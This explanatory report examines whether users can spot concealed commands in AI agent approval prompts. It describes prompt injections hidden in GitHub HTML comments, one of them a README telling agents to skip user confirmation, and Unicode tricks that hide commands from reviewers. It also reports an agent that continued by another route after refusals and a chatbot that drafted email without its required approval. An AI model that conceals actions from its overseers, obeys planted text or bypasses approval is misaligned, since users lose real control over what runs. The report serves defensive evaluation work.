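# Whether users can detect concealed content in AI agent approval prompts

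## What an approval prompt asks of the person who reads it

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that combines a language model with ordinary software to call and execute external tools. These tools let the agent run commands, edit files or use websites. Because an agent can delete a file or send a message, many agents stop before some actions and show an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse the action. The prompt works as a safeguard only if the person reading it can tell a request that should go ahead from one that shouldn't. That becomes hard, and sometimes impossible, when the request contains a concealed second command, one that would run on approval but that the reader does not see or recognise.

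### From a tool call to a prompt

A language model produces only text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and supplies its inputs. For the tool that runs shell commands, the input is the command itself. (A shell is a program that runs typed commands.) The software around the model, called the harness, reads the tool call before anything runs. It can execute the call, block it, or hold it and show the person a prompt. The agent then waits for her answer. If she approves, the harness executes the call. If she refuses, the harness returns the refusal to the model as the result of the call. According to the developer site AI Hero, the agent then tries another approach or asks what she would prefer.

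Anthropic shows a typical prompt in its documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent. The prompt contains:

- a title, "Bash command" (Bash is a common shell)
- a description in plain English, "Run the test suite"
- the command, `npm test`
- a line stating that the command requires approval, and a question asking whether to proceed
- four options: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form; yes, and switch to automatic review; no

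The model writes both the description and the command, but the shell runs only the command. If the model has made a mistake or followed an instruction that somebody planted in a web page it read (a prompt injection), the description can be wrong too. It can also describe part of the command accurately and omit the rest.

The three versions of "yes" differ in how much they authorize. Plain approval covers one action. "Don't ask again" saves a rule that lasts into future sessions in the same project, and Anthropic offers it only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow. The third option passes later decisions to a second model.

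### One line, two commands

Consider this line:

```
ls; date
```

Suppose an approval prompt shows the line `ls; date`. `ls` lists the contents of the current folder and `date` prints the date and time. The semicolon separates the two commands, so the shell runs both, and a single approval covers both. Nothing is hidden, but a reader who doesn't know what the semicolon does could easily mistake `date` for an option of `ls`, perhaps one that sorts the files by date.

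The second command takes up six characters, counting the semicolon and the space. If those characters fall outside the visible part of the prompt, or look like something else, the reader sees a request to list a folder.

Claude Code recognises seven separators of this kind, including the semicolon, `&&` and the line break. It splits the line at each one and checks every part against the user's permission rules, so permission for one command doesn't extend to the others. The software therefore checks two commands separately, while the person sees one line and gives one answer. Claude Code asks for approval when it can't fully parse a command, and always when a command is longer than 10,000 characters, which would fill 125 lines of a terminal 80 characters wide. Asking is a sensible alternative to running these commands unexamined, but it leaves the person to judge the commands that the program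 could not fully analyse.

### Four steps between a concealed command and a refusal

For a person to stop a second command because of what it is, four things have to happen:

1. **Display.** The prompt puts the command on the screen in a form that a person can see.
2. **Looking.** The person's eyes reach it.
3. **Recognition.** She understands that it is a command and that it doesn't belong in this request.
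4. **Refusal.** She says no.

Each depends on the one before, so the chance of success is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(stopped) = P(displayed) × P(looked at, if displayed) × P(recognised, if looked at) × P(refused, if recognised)

If each of the four terms is set to 0.9 for illustration, the product is about 0.66, so about a third of the concealed commands would get through even though every step looks reliable. If the first term is zero, the product is zero regardless of the other three.

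Care and training affect only the last three terms. Suppose that two tool calls, one harmless and one with a concealed addition, look identical on the screen. The reader can't tell them apart from the prompt. If training makes her more suspicious, so that she refuses 30% of the prompts that look like this, she will refuse 30% of the harmful ones and 30% of the harmless ones. She may have other grounds for suspicion, such as the agent having just visited an odd website, but those don't come from the prompt. Only a change to the software that draws the prompt can fix a failure of display.

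When a prompt fails only partly, for example by cutting off a long command but marking the cut, a careful reader can open the rest. It makes sense to train users to do so.

### Detection rate and false alarm rate

People also refuse requests for reasons that have nothing to do with a concealed command. They are in a hurry, or they dislike the look of the file name. Such a refusal stops the command all the same, so a count of stopped commands can't by itself show that anybody noticed anything. A fair test needs two numbers:

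- The **detection rate** is the share of dangerous or altered items that people refuse or report.
- The **false alarm rate** is the share of harmless items that people refuse or report.

Take 100 prompts, of which 10 hold a concealed command and 90 are harmless. The figures for these four readers are invented.

| Reader | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 10 of 10 (100%) | 90 of 90 (100%) |
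| Approves everything | 0 of 10 (0%) | 0 of 90 (0%) |
| Refuses every other prompt without reading | 5 of 10 (50%) | 45 of 90 (50%) |
| Reads, and notices most of the additions | 8 of 10 (80%) | 9 of 90 (10%) |

A reader who refuses every prompt has a perfect detection rate, but the agent never does any work that needs her approval. She could get the same protection by switching it off. The useful measure is the difference between how often a reader refuses dangerous prompts and how often she refuses safe ones. If the two rates are equal, whether at 50% or 100%, her answers carry no information about which prompts were dangerous.

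When dangerous prompts are rare, even a modest false alarm rate means refusing many harmless requests for each dangerous one stopped. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, the last reader in the table will refuse about a hundred harmless requests and have an 80% chance of stopping the dangerous one.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Yan measured how many of the seven each permission design blocked and how much of the required work still got done. The second measure matters because a design that blocked everything would have scored highest on the first.

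### Who decides, and when

Asking a person to approve every action is one way to control an agent. People can also write rules in advance, or let a second model decide which actions to allow. Most products now combine these methods.

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 systems that researchers and developers had proposed for letting users set an agent's permissions, and in May and June 2026 they tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Only three of the 21 proposals relied on a person to judge actions as they came up, not counting those that consult the user after software has detected a violation. Four of the five commercial agents did so at least some of the time. Per-action approval is therefore more common in these products than in the proposals, although five agents from two companies is a small sample and the products change quickly.

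**Per-action approval** gives the person the most control and requires the most attention. Claude Code's default had been to ask about every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In Michael and Roesner's trial, ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that fell under a permission setting and offered no way to grant it in advance. Michael and Roesner warn that people who face too many prompts tend to grant too much.

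**Standing rules** set in advance how a class of actions is handled. Claude Code applies deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. Its rules for shell commands match the text of the command, and Anthropic cautions that a rule may miss the same program when the command is written differently. It recommends a sandbox for a firm boundary, because a sandbox limits which files and network addresses a command can reach, however the command is written.

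Rules also leave many decisions to the prompt. One group in Yan's experiment set their own rule for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and opening private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which meant a prompt would still appear. The average number of prompts fell from 18.0 to 10.9, but this group blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the unrequested activity (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) than people who approved every action individually. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through under the rules, 133 had a person's explicit approval. Yan compared whole designs, so the experiment doesn't identify which feature caused the difference.

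In automatic review, a second model decides on approval requests instead of the user. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its coding agent, Codex, works freely inside a sandbox and must ask before acting outside it. Those requests go to the user by default, but a setting sends eligible ones to a reviewing agent. OpenAI says it separates the two roles because training pushes the main agent to finish the task, which makes an approval boundary another obstacle, while the reviewer only has to judge whether the action should run.

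From version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, interactive sessions start with automatic review switched on unless a setting or an organisation's configuration changes this. Anthropic says the feature reduces prompts but does not guarantee safety. Explicit "ask" rules still produce a prompt. Claude Code also goes back to asking the user after the reviewing model has blocked three actions in a row, or twenty in a session. The user then has to judge a kind of action that the reviewing model has just blocked.

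Michael and Roesner's main complaint about automatic review is that users can't always tell when it is operating. On at least three occasions, they found that the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval", so skill in reading prompts would not have helped the user.

### How practitioners say they read prompts

Software practitioners probably see more of these prompts than anyone else. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 of them and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, 31.8% check which file the request names, 25.2% concentrate on the command or the title, and 20.6% approve by default. These habits overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100%. A third said they had become less careful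 over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate.

These are volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour. Nobody watched them read, and the study measured neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate. Half of the professional sample said they read carefully, which is better treated as an upper limit on how many do than as an estimate. The figure is even weaker evidence that they recognised what they were approving. One interviewee described approving an action and getting a different result from the one expected. The same interviewee refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent's new approach respected those refusals.

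Of the respondents, 76.6% said they check requests more carefully when they involve writing, deleting or raising the agent's privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Almost all (98.1%) said they are more willing to grant read-only access. These habits are a reasonable way to ration attention, but they depend entirely on how a request looks. A request that conceals a second command behind `ls` looks read-only and seems to fit the task, so people who followed these habits would give it very little attention.

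## Finding out what the prompt leaves off the screen

Checking how a request looks helps only if the screen shows what will run. The Unicode Consortium explains that two lines of source code can look identical or confusingly similar on the screen even though the stored text differs. An approval prompt with this fault misleads even careful readers. Whether the screen matches the stored text is also the easiest part of a prompt to test, because an evaluator can compare the two directly and doesn't need to recruit participants.

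### How stored text becomes visible text

A computer stores text as numbers. Unicode gives each character its own number, the code point, which people write as U+ followed by hexadecimal digits. The Latin letter "a" is U+0061. The shape that appears on the screen, the glyph, comes from a font. Boucher and Anderson, in *Trojan Source*, describe the steps from one to the other:

1. The program reads the stored bytes and works out the code points. In UTF-8, a very common encoding, each code point takes one to four bytes.
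2. It looks up the character that each code point stands for.
3. It applies the control characters, which affect the text around them, for example by starting a new line or reversing the direction of writing.
4. It draws the font's glyph for each character that has one.

The program also has to fit the glyphs into a window. It wraps long lines, cuts them off, or makes the reader scroll to see the rest.

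None of this happens to the text that runs. Compilers and interpreters, the programs that translate or execute code, generally don't process formatting characters before they parse the text. A shell is an interpreter, so it works from the stored characters rather than the displayed text that the person judges.

### Four classes of concealment

Sorting concealment by what a careful reader could have seen gives four categories: invisible characters, characters that look like others, characters displayed in a changed order, and text outside the visible area.

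Hidden characters, such as the zero width space, don't show on the screen. Many have ordinary uses. Persian spelling relies on one to keep certain letters from joining, and some flag emoji contain them. A language model still receives hidden characters, so a message made up entirely of them can reach the model from a page that looks blank. A shell doesn't translate such a message into letters, so hidden characters are a poor way to conceal a whole second command, but they can change a name. When Boucher and Anderson put a hidden character into the name of a function, most of the compilers they tested stopped with an error and one gave a warning. SQL and zsh, the default shell on Macs, raised no error.

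A few control characters are invisible and also change how the text around them is displayed. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), a study of how well GPT models understand disguised code, lists the backspace character, which can remove nearby characters from the display. The main remaining sign of hidden characters is length, because the computer's character count is higher than the number of characters the reader can see. In an editable field, the cursor may also stay in place for one press of the arrow key when it passes a hidden character.

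Lookalike characters are visible, but readers mistake them for other characters. In July 2000, fraudsters registered a version of paypal.com with a capital "I" in place of the final "l". Unicode contains many more such pairs, including the Cyrillic and Latin "x". Boucher and Anderson wrote two functions whose names both appeared as `sayHello`, one of them spelled with a Cyrillic "Н", and the technique worked in 10 of the 12 languages they tested, including Bash. The Unicode Consortium publishes a list of characters that share a glyph. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* notes that other characters look alike only in certain fonts.

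A lookalike character can conceal which program, file or address a command names. It can't conceal a whole second command, because every letter of that command is still on the screen. The text stays the same length, since one character replaces another. The reader may notice a slightly different shape, and a search for the word as she would type it finds nothing. Spotting the substitution by eye depends on the reader as well as the font.

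Direction controls change the order in which characters are displayed. Unicode includes them for text that mixes English with Hebrew or Arabic, which run from right to left. If one precedes the letters a, b, c, the screen can show c, b, a. Readers may see all the text and still be misled, because a comment can look like an instruction or an instruction like a comment. The effect stops at the end of the line. In an editor, the cursor jumps around when the reader moves through the line with the arrow keys, and so does a selection made character by character. The syntax colouring may also look wrong. A prompt that displays the command as fixed, single-coloured text offers few of these cues.

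Text can also be hidden outside the visible area, without any unusual characters. Blank space can push it out of view, a long line can wrap beyond the bottom of the window, or the program can cut the command short. A standard terminal window of 80 columns and 24 rows holds only 1,920 characters. This kind of concealment leaves the most cues, such as a scroll bar, an ellipsis, a line count, or a button to show the rest. However, these cues depend on how the interface is designed, and macOS can hide scroll bars until the user scrolls.

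Line breaks are worth checking separately. Unicode has several ways to represent a new line, so a display may start a new line where the interpreter doesn't, or the reverse. The Unicode Consortium lists line break spoofing as a form of deception in source code. In a shell, where a line break separates commands, the user would then see a different number of commands than the shell runs.

### The same character in different programs

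There is no fixed list of invisible characters. In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026) looked for characters that could mark a document without changing its appearance, so that its author could later check whether a model had been trained on it. They rendered each of the 235 code points in Unicode's "Control" and "Format" categories in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file (a plain-text table). After they discarded those that drew a glyph, such as the Arabic number sign, or disturbed the layout, such as the right-to-left override, 130 remained.

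Li and colleagues warn that whether the 130 characters are invisible may depend on context. Some may appear as a glyph or a space in certain browsers and editors. The count of hidden characters is also incomplete because they tested only two categories. Variation selectors, which choose between versions of a glyph and are usually invisible themselves, belong to another category.

Boucher and Anderson opened text containing direction controls in common code editors in October 2021 and also found that the display depended on the program. In this selection of their results, "misleading order" means that the editor displayed the deceptive version with no visible sign of a problem.

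| Editor | Windows | macOS | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Studio Code | Misleading order | Misleading order | Misleading order |
| Eclipse | Mangled text | Misleading order | Misleading order |
| Emacs | Misleading order | Underscores | Misleading order |
| vim | Mangled text | Code points | Code points |
| IntelliJ | Control characters shown | Control characters shown | Control characters shown |
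| Sublime Text | Controls ignored | Controls ignored | Controls ignored |

Three of these six editors gave different results on different operating systems. An agent that runs in a terminal depends partly on the terminal program to display its prompt, so the same version of the agent may show a command accurately on one machine and misleadingly on another. Testers should therefore report the agent's version, the operating system, the terminal or browser, the font and the window size with each result.

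### Comparing the stored text with the screen

An evaluator needs the exact text that the harness will pass to the shell and a screenshot of the approval prompt for the same request. She should take the text from the tool call, not from the model's description of it. Someone who hasn't seen that text then types out the command from the screenshot, and a program compares the two versions code point by code point.

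Copying the command from the prompt would be quicker but can give the wrong answer. According to Boucher and Anderson, direction controls survive copying and pasting in most modern browsers, editors and operating systems, so the copy could match the stored text while the screen showed something else. Other programs drop hidden characters. Li and colleagues made a PDF in which 20 of their characters were both invisible and recoverable, then copied the text out of several viewers. Evince and Gmail's viewer returned all 20, Chrome 19, Acrobat Reader six and Firefox none. Copied text can therefore differ from both the stored text and what appears on screen.

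Typing from the picture exposes all four classes, as these harmless examples show:

| Stored text | On the screen | Code points | Bytes in UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `date` | date | 4 | 4 |
| `date` and a zero width space | date | 5 | 7 |
| `date` with a Cyrillic "a" | date | 4 | 5 |
| "etad" between two direction controls | date | 6 | 10 |
| `ls; date` in a field two characters wide | ls | 8 | 8 |

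A typist would enter four Latin letters for each of the first four rows, and the comparison would flag three of those rows. Counting code points would miss the Cyrillic letter. Counting bytes would catch it, but would also flag an ordinary French file name with accented letters, because those take extra bytes too.

Typists are bad at counting spaces and may correct an odd spelling without thinking, so a second test with pairs of requests is worth adding. The evaluator prepares two requests that differ only in the part that might disappear, displays both under the same conditions and compares the screenshots pixel by pixel. If the screenshots are identical, no reader could use that view to tell the requests apart. If they differ, the information is on the screen, although the difference may be a single pixel that nobody would notice.

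An evaluator can quickly test for text outside the visible area with a numbered command, such as `echo 1 2 3` continued to 2,000, which only prints the numbers. The last number on the screen shows where the prompt stops, and she can then check whether anything marks the cut. She should repeat the test in a small window, because a developer with a large monitor may never have seen the prompt truncate a command.

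A difference between the stored text and what appears on the screen does not prove bad intent. Before publishing, Boucher and Anderson had GitHub, where much of the world's open-source software is developed, search more than a billion changes to source code for unclosed direction controls. The search found 7,444 cases, and 98.8% of the results were false positives. They suspect that developers' tools inserted most of them automatically. These characters should be even rarer in a shell command for an English-language project, so pausing on every one seems reasonable.

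### Trojan Source

Most of what developers know about this problem goes back to 2021. On 25 July of that year, Boucher and Anderson, computer scientists at Cambridge, began warning software suppliers about what they called Trojan Source attacks, giving them 99 days to respond before publishing. They had shown that direction controls could make a program look like a different, equally plausible program. In one of their Python examples, Alice has 100 in the bank and the code on the screen appears to subtract 50. When the program runs, she still has 100, because an instruction that looks like part of a comment ends the function before the subtraction.

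Researchers built example programs in 12 languages. Each program looked as if it would print nothing but printed a message when it ran. Bash was one of the languages, so the result is directly relevant to prompts that display shell commands. However, the examples depended on comments and quoted text, and a short command often has neither.

All 19 organisations they first contacted confirmed receiving the report, and nine committed to releasing a patch. GitHub added a warning banner and began showing direction controls as code points. Bitbucket, a similar site, also shows code points. GitLab and Visual Studio Code mark both direction controls and possible lookalikes. The Rust compiler now stops with an error, and GCC, a widely used C compiler, gives a warning. The Java team made no such change because it considered this a problem for code editors, not for the language.

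The Unicode standard changed more slowly. *Avoiding Source Code Spoofing* (Davis, Leroy and colleagues, 2022) proposed a working group on the differences between what a developer sees and what a compiler processes. According to the Unicode Consortium (2023), the group first produced additions to the core specifications in September 2022 and then a separate technical standard for handling source code.

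These repairs protect people who read code in the repaired programs. If another program draws the approval prompt, that program's developer has to make the same repairs, even when the prompt appears next to a patched editor.

Boucher and Anderson's Trojan Source demonstrated a display failure and tested no readers, though it is sometimes cited as evidence that people can't spot concealed code. Where the display hid the deception completely, no such test was necessary. In other cases some cues remained, as certain editors coloured the deceptive lines strangely and the cursor usually jumped. Boucher and Anderson expected that most developers wouldn't notice the colouring. They may well be right, but they had no detection rate to support it. They also recall an attempt to plant a backdoor in a Unix kernel by changing `==` to `=`. Experienced developers caught that change, which was only one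 character but was visible on the screen.

### Hidden text for AI agents on GitHub

Concealed text can influence an agent before any approval prompt appears. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) measured how often people hide text for AI agents on GitHub. Developers use the site to report problems (issues) and propose changes (pull requests), and agents increasingly sort and answer these. GitHub doesn't display HTML comments, which are notes in a page's source, but an agent that receives the raw text gets them too.

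Nakibly and Babo examined about 145 million items. Roughly 95 million were the issues and pull requests that users created in public projects from June to September 2026, which they collected in full. Another 48 million or so came from an archive that also holds comments and reviews, and two million were READMEs, the introductory pages of software projects. For everything except the READMEs, they narrowed the material down as follows:

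| Stage | Items left |
|---|---|
| Issues, pull requests and comments | 142,716,078 |
| Contain hidden text, after removal of routine software markers | 4,902,477 |
| A fast model flags a possible instruction to an AI | 34,448 |
| A stronger model keeps the item | 13,141 |
| Some hidden text did not come from the project's own template | 5,251 |
| Human reviewers confirm the finding | 2,281 |

The human review was essential. The stronger model had labelled 1,019 of the last 5,251 items as attacks, but the reviewers agreed with only 32 of those labels. They also found 11 attacks among items that the model had kept under a different label.

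The 2,281 findings, about 16 per million items, served four purposes:

- In 1,519 cases (67%), projects were coordinating their own agents. One agent might leave a note claiming a task so that the others would skip it.
- 374 (16%) steered what an AI would write. Several dozen asked an AI reviewer to comment in Japanese.
- 345 (15%) restricted agents, for example by telling them not to edit a section reserved for humans.
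- 43 (2%) were attacks on other people's agents, most often to steal passwords or access keys.

Most of this text is harmless, but it means that a person and an agent can open the same issue and see different text. One pull request contained a full implementation plan labelled as invisible to human reviewers. One project's README told agents to run a long series of download and training steps without asking the user for confirmation. If a command in an approval prompt looks odd, the user might sensibly open the issue the agent was working on, but the page could look completely normal.

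Nakibly and Babo also replayed the 43 attacks against five current models with simulated tools. Four models never carried out the hidden instruction. The fifth, a small, fast model, did so at least partly in eight cases (19%), and in none after the researchers removed the HTML comments. The experiment shows that the attacks can work, but with only one response per model for each attack, it provides little evidence of how often they would succeed in practice.

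The researchers searched issues, pull requests and comments only for HTML comments, which is why all 2,281 findings there used them. In the READMEs they searched for four techniques and confirmed findings in 107 projects, of which 105 used HTML comments and only one used hidden characters. Hidden characters appeared in 1,777 READMEs, nearly always for a legitimate reason such as an emoji. The totals are lower bounds because the archive covered only a small part of GitHub's recent comments, nobody rechecked the items that the models had discarded, and instructions in plain view didn't count.

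The rate of 16 per million also describes GitHub items. An evaluator can't convert it into a share of approval prompts, because an agent may read thousands of items without proposing a risky action, or read one and propose several.

There is much less evidence on the prompts themselves. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, 2026) reports an automated test, with no human participants, in which one of eight techniques kept text out of a simulated approval view. *GhostApproval*, a July 2026 disclosure by the security company Wiz, describes prompts in several coding assistants that misnamed what an approved action would change. Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed the problem, while two other vendors only acknowledged the report. Anthropic rejected the report as outside its threat model but later said it had added a warning before the report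 arrived.

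## Judging how well people tell lookalike characters apart

Comparing screenshots can show that a difference appears on screen, but experiments with people are needed to find out whether anyone notices it. Most such experiments on lookalike characters come from research on phishing, in which criminals lure people to a fake website whose address resembles a real one. They are relevant to approval prompts because commands also contain names, which a lookalike character can change.

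### The homograph attack

On 7 April 2000, an anonymous website imitating the Bloomberg news service falsely reported that PairGain Technologies was about to be sold for roughly twice its market value. PairGain's shares jumped 31% and then fell steeply. The link used a numerical address instead of a domain name, so an attentive reader had a reason to be suspicious.

In *The Homograph Attack* (2002), Gabrilovich and Gontmakher argued that forgers would soon be able to make much more convincing fake web addresses. Standards bodies were preparing to allow domain names in national alphabets. (A domain name is the part of a web address that identifies the site, such as example.com.) Several Russian letters look exactly like Latin ones, so a forger could register a second bloomberg.com with a Russian "o" or "e" in it. To prove this was possible, Gabrilovich and Gontmakher registered a version of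 microsoft.com with a Russian "c" and Russian "o"s.

They thought that a name with zeros in place of the letter "o" was easy to tell from the real one, but that Russian letters could mislead even very careful readers. They did not test either claim on people. Later experiments support the claim about Russian letters but also show that people miss some plainly visible changes.

### Why readers pass over a changed letter

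Fluent readers usually recognise a familiar word as a whole rather than letter by letter, helped by what they expect to find there. This makes reading fast, and it also explains why writers miss misprints in their own text. Someone who expects "paypal" and sees "paypai" may well read "paypal". *Why Phishing Works* (Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst, 2006) lists replacing the "l" with an "i" or the digit 1 among the substitutions that can escape notice.

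Familiarity with a string can make lookalike characters easier or harder to spot. A reader who knows the correct spelling has something to check against, but she is also more likely to recognise the word without checking it. She has to read an unfamiliar string, such as a random file name, letter by letter, with no correct version to compare it with. A single command often contains both kinds of string, such as a well-known program name followed by a file path she has never seen.

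### Three different tasks

Experiments on lookalikes ask people to do one of three things, and a result for one of them says little about the others.

- Some participants compare two strings side by side. Both versions are on the screen, and the only question is whether they differ or look confusingly similar.
- Others judge one string alone. They know that it may be wrong, but they have to compare it with their memory of the correct version.
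- In the hardest task, people have to notice a change while they are doing something else. Nobody has told them to look for one, and catching it isn't what they are trying to do.

An approval prompt usually resembles the hardest task. The user wants the agent to finish a job, and the prompt interrupts her to show a command without the correct version next to it. The task becomes judging a single string only if she already suspects the command. It becomes a side-by-side comparison if she looks up the correct name, perhaps in her own earlier instruction, and compares the two.

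### Ratings of character pairs

Suzuki, Chiba and colleagues (2019), in *ShamFinder*, studied the side-by-side task in its simplest form. They were building a database of lookalike characters for software that detects forged domain names automatically, and they wanted to know whether people found its entries confusing. They drew each character as a black-and-white image of 32 by 32 pixels and counted the pixels that differed between two characters:

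Δ = number of pixels, out of 1,024, that are black in one image and white in the other

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, then saw two characters in one picture and rated the pair from 1 ("very distinct") to 5 ("very confusing"). Suzuki and colleagues paired Latin letters with possible lookalikes, using 20 pairs at each level of Δ from 0 to 8. They obtained 900 usable ratings from 10 people.

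At a difference of four pixels, the average rating was 3.57 and the median was "confusing". At five pixels, the average was 2.57 and the median was "distinct". The choice of pairs could explain part of this large drop, since there were only 20 at each level. Still, people seem to notice very small differences when they can see both characters at once.

The ratings also come from careful people, because Suzuki and colleagues discarded all the answers of anyone who called two identical shapes distinct or two random characters confusing. More importantly, the participants judged pairs of characters and never had to find a changed one, so a rating of "distinct" doesn't mean that somebody would spot the character in the middle of a command.

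In a second experiment, Suzuki and colleagues compared their own pairs with pairs from the Unicode Consortium's list of confusable characters. The median rating for both was "confusing", but raters found the official pairs less confusing on average and often called a few of them "very distinct". Among characters allowed in domain names, the official list has three lookalikes for the letter "e", while the researchers' database has 26. Across the Latin alphabet, the totals are 141 and 351. Someone who tests an approval prompt with characters only from the official list would therefore include some that people easily tell apart and leave out many that they find confusing.

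Non-Latin scripts also have lookalike characters. Suzuki and colleagues give the example of a Japanese katakana letter replacing a Chinese character in the word for an institute of technology. In *DomainScouter*, Chiba, Hasegawa and colleagues (2019) searched more than 4.4 million registered domain names with non-English characters and found many deceptive ones that imitated non-English brands. A test that covers only English commands could miss problems that users of other languages face.

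### Verdicts on a single address

In *Human Factors in Homograph Attack Recognition*, Thao, Sawaya and colleagues (2019) showed 2,067 internet users in Japan 18 domain names, one at a time, and asked whether each was safe and why. Eleven names were forgeries of well-known ones. The other seven were genuine but mostly less familiar, such as amazonaws.com, which belongs to Amazon's cloud computing service.

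The participants' reasons make this experiment especially useful, because a participant can call a forgery unsafe without having seen anything wrong with it. Thao and colleagues therefore counted a forgery as recognised only if the participant called it unsafe and gave an appropriate reason, such as a missing letter, rather than "I have a feeling". The table shows selected results, with the "unsafe" shares calculated from the published counts.

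| Domain name | Called it unsafe | Gave an appropriate reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forgery that looks identical to amazon.com | 32% | 0% |
| Forgery that looks identical to google.com | 31% | 0% |
| Forgery that looks identical to paypal.com | 63% | 0% |
| booking.com with a nearly identical "g" | 63% | 0.2% |
| amazon.com with a small visible change | 76% | 23% |
| paypâl.com | 92% | 17% |
| goole.co.jp | 69% | 8% |
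| faeceb0ok.com | 89% | 23% |
| amazonaws.com (genuine) | 87% | – |
| expedia.co.jp (genuine) | 68% | – |
| vi-vn.facebook.com (genuine) | 94% | – |

Nobody recognised the three forgeries that looked identical to the real name, and only four people recognised the one with the altered "g". Yet between 31% and 63% of people called these names unsafe. Those who rejected the three identical names can't have been reacting to the forgery, because the real name would have looked the same. The figures for those three therefore show how often people reject an ordinary-looking address when asked about it in a security survey.

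That makes the identical forgeries a useful baseline for the visible ones. Thao and colleagues report that on average 16.6% of participants recognised a visibly altered name, but this is probably too low as an estimate of how many noticed something. People often sense that a word looks wrong without being able to explain it. Suppose that everyone who notices a change calls the name unsafe, and that everyone else answers as people did for the identical forgery of the same brand. Then:

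share who noticed = (unsafe for visible change − unsafe for identical forgery) / (1 − unsafe for identical forgery)

For Amazon this gives (0.76 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32), or about 65%, and for PayPal about 77%. These estimates are rough, because seeing both versions of a name may have affected the answers, but they suggest that most people notice an odd accent in a well-known name when they see the name by itself and are asked whether it is safe.

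On average, participants called 86% of the genuine names unsafe, compared with 84% of the visibly altered forgeries, so their verdicts didn't separate the two groups. Thao and colleagues had chosen genuine names that might arouse suspicion, including sex.com, so the false alarm rate for everyday addresses would surely be lower. Even so, many participants seem to have judged whether a name looked familiar rather than whether it was genuine. Familiarity would be a poor guide to approval prompts, because harmless commands contain many unfamiliar names and good forgeries are designed to look familiar.

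### Do knowledge and experience help?

Thao and colleagues measured security knowledge with an 18-question quiz. Their most consistent result was that people who scored higher were better at recognising visibly altered forgeries but worse at accepting genuine names. General suspicion would produce the same pattern, so the result is weak evidence that knowledge helps people tell forged names from genuine ones.

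The effect of brand familiarity is inconsistent. In an analysis of the seven visibly altered names, people who used the brands more often did slightly better, but only 146 of the 2,067 participants had usable answers for all seven. When Thao and colleagues analysed each name separately, frequent use was associated with better recognition of the altered Amazon name and worse recognition of the altered Coinbase name. Across all 18 names and all participants, people who used the brands more often had lower scores. These results don't justify assuming that developers will catch a forged name because they type the real one every day.

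After the first round, Thao and colleagues explained the homograph attack and asked the participants to judge the same 18 names again. Working in computing had no statistically significant relationship with the score before the explanation (p = 0.083), but it did afterwards (p = 0.022). The researchers conclude that people who work in the field learn fastest. The evidence for this is thin, because comparing two p-values on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold doesn't test whether this group improved more than the others.

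The participants were also reading names in the Latin alphabet, which isn't the usual script for Japanese. In the analysis of 146 people, those who knew only Japanese did worse on the visible forgeries. English-speaking developers might well be better at spotting a stray accent, but practice would not help with letters that look identical.

### When the address is one detail among many

In everyday use, an address appears alongside much else that looks right. Dhamija and colleagues tested people in this situation by showing 22 students and university staff 20 working websites on a laptop and asking which were fraudulent. Nineteen sites counted towards the score, of which seven were genuine and 12 were fake. Participants knew there would be fakes. According to the results for each site, they identified 53% of the fake sites on average and wrongly rejected 25% of the genuine ones.

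The most successful fake copied the home page of Bank of the West and used the address bankofthevvest.com, with two "v"s in place of the "w". Twenty of the 22 participants accepted it. Of the other two, one spotted an outdated date on the page, and one, who had no particular security knowledge, noticed the double "v".

This failure happened at more than one of the steps between display and refusal. Five participants never used the address bar in their judgments, so a change there couldn't affect their answers. Of the 17 who did use it, one saw the change. Three participants said they trusted the site mainly because its address was correct. One of them, a customer of the bank with expert knowledge of security, said that the "BOW/index.html" in the address matched his memory of the real site.

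People who accepted the fake felt fairly sure, with an average confidence of 4.2 out of 5, while the two who rejected it averaged 3.0. A user's confidence in a command is therefore not a reliable sign that she has read it correctly.

Most participants mentioned the content of the page, and two were impressed by an animated bear that seemed too much trouble to copy. *Deceit and Deception*, a larger phishing study, describes a similar effect, in which unusual-looking addresses such as www-wellsfargo.com could still earn high ratings for authenticity if they fitted the content of the page. The agent's description and the task in progress could well have the same influence in an approval prompt. Readers have little reason to examine the spelling of a file path that seems to belong to the current project.

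The bank experiment had only 22 participants, and a double "v" is a different change from an accent, so the gap between one person in 22 and the estimates of 65% and 77% doesn't cleanly measure the effect of the surrounding page. The gap is still consistent with people noticing much less when they see more than the name.

Browser makers have since tried to keep the most deceptive addresses off the screen. Firefox and Chrome show a coded version of some names that mix alphabets. In *Assessing Browser-level Defense against IDN-based Phishing*, Hu, Jan and colleagues (2021) ran more than 9,000 test cases on versions of five major desktop browsers and two mobile ones from January 2015 to April 2020. (An IDN, or internationalized domain name, contains characters from outside basic English.) Every browser had gaps in its rules, and Chrome at one point began allowing certain lookalikes again. Hu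 and colleagues also ran a user study and found that the lookalikes the browsers missed were still highly deceptive.

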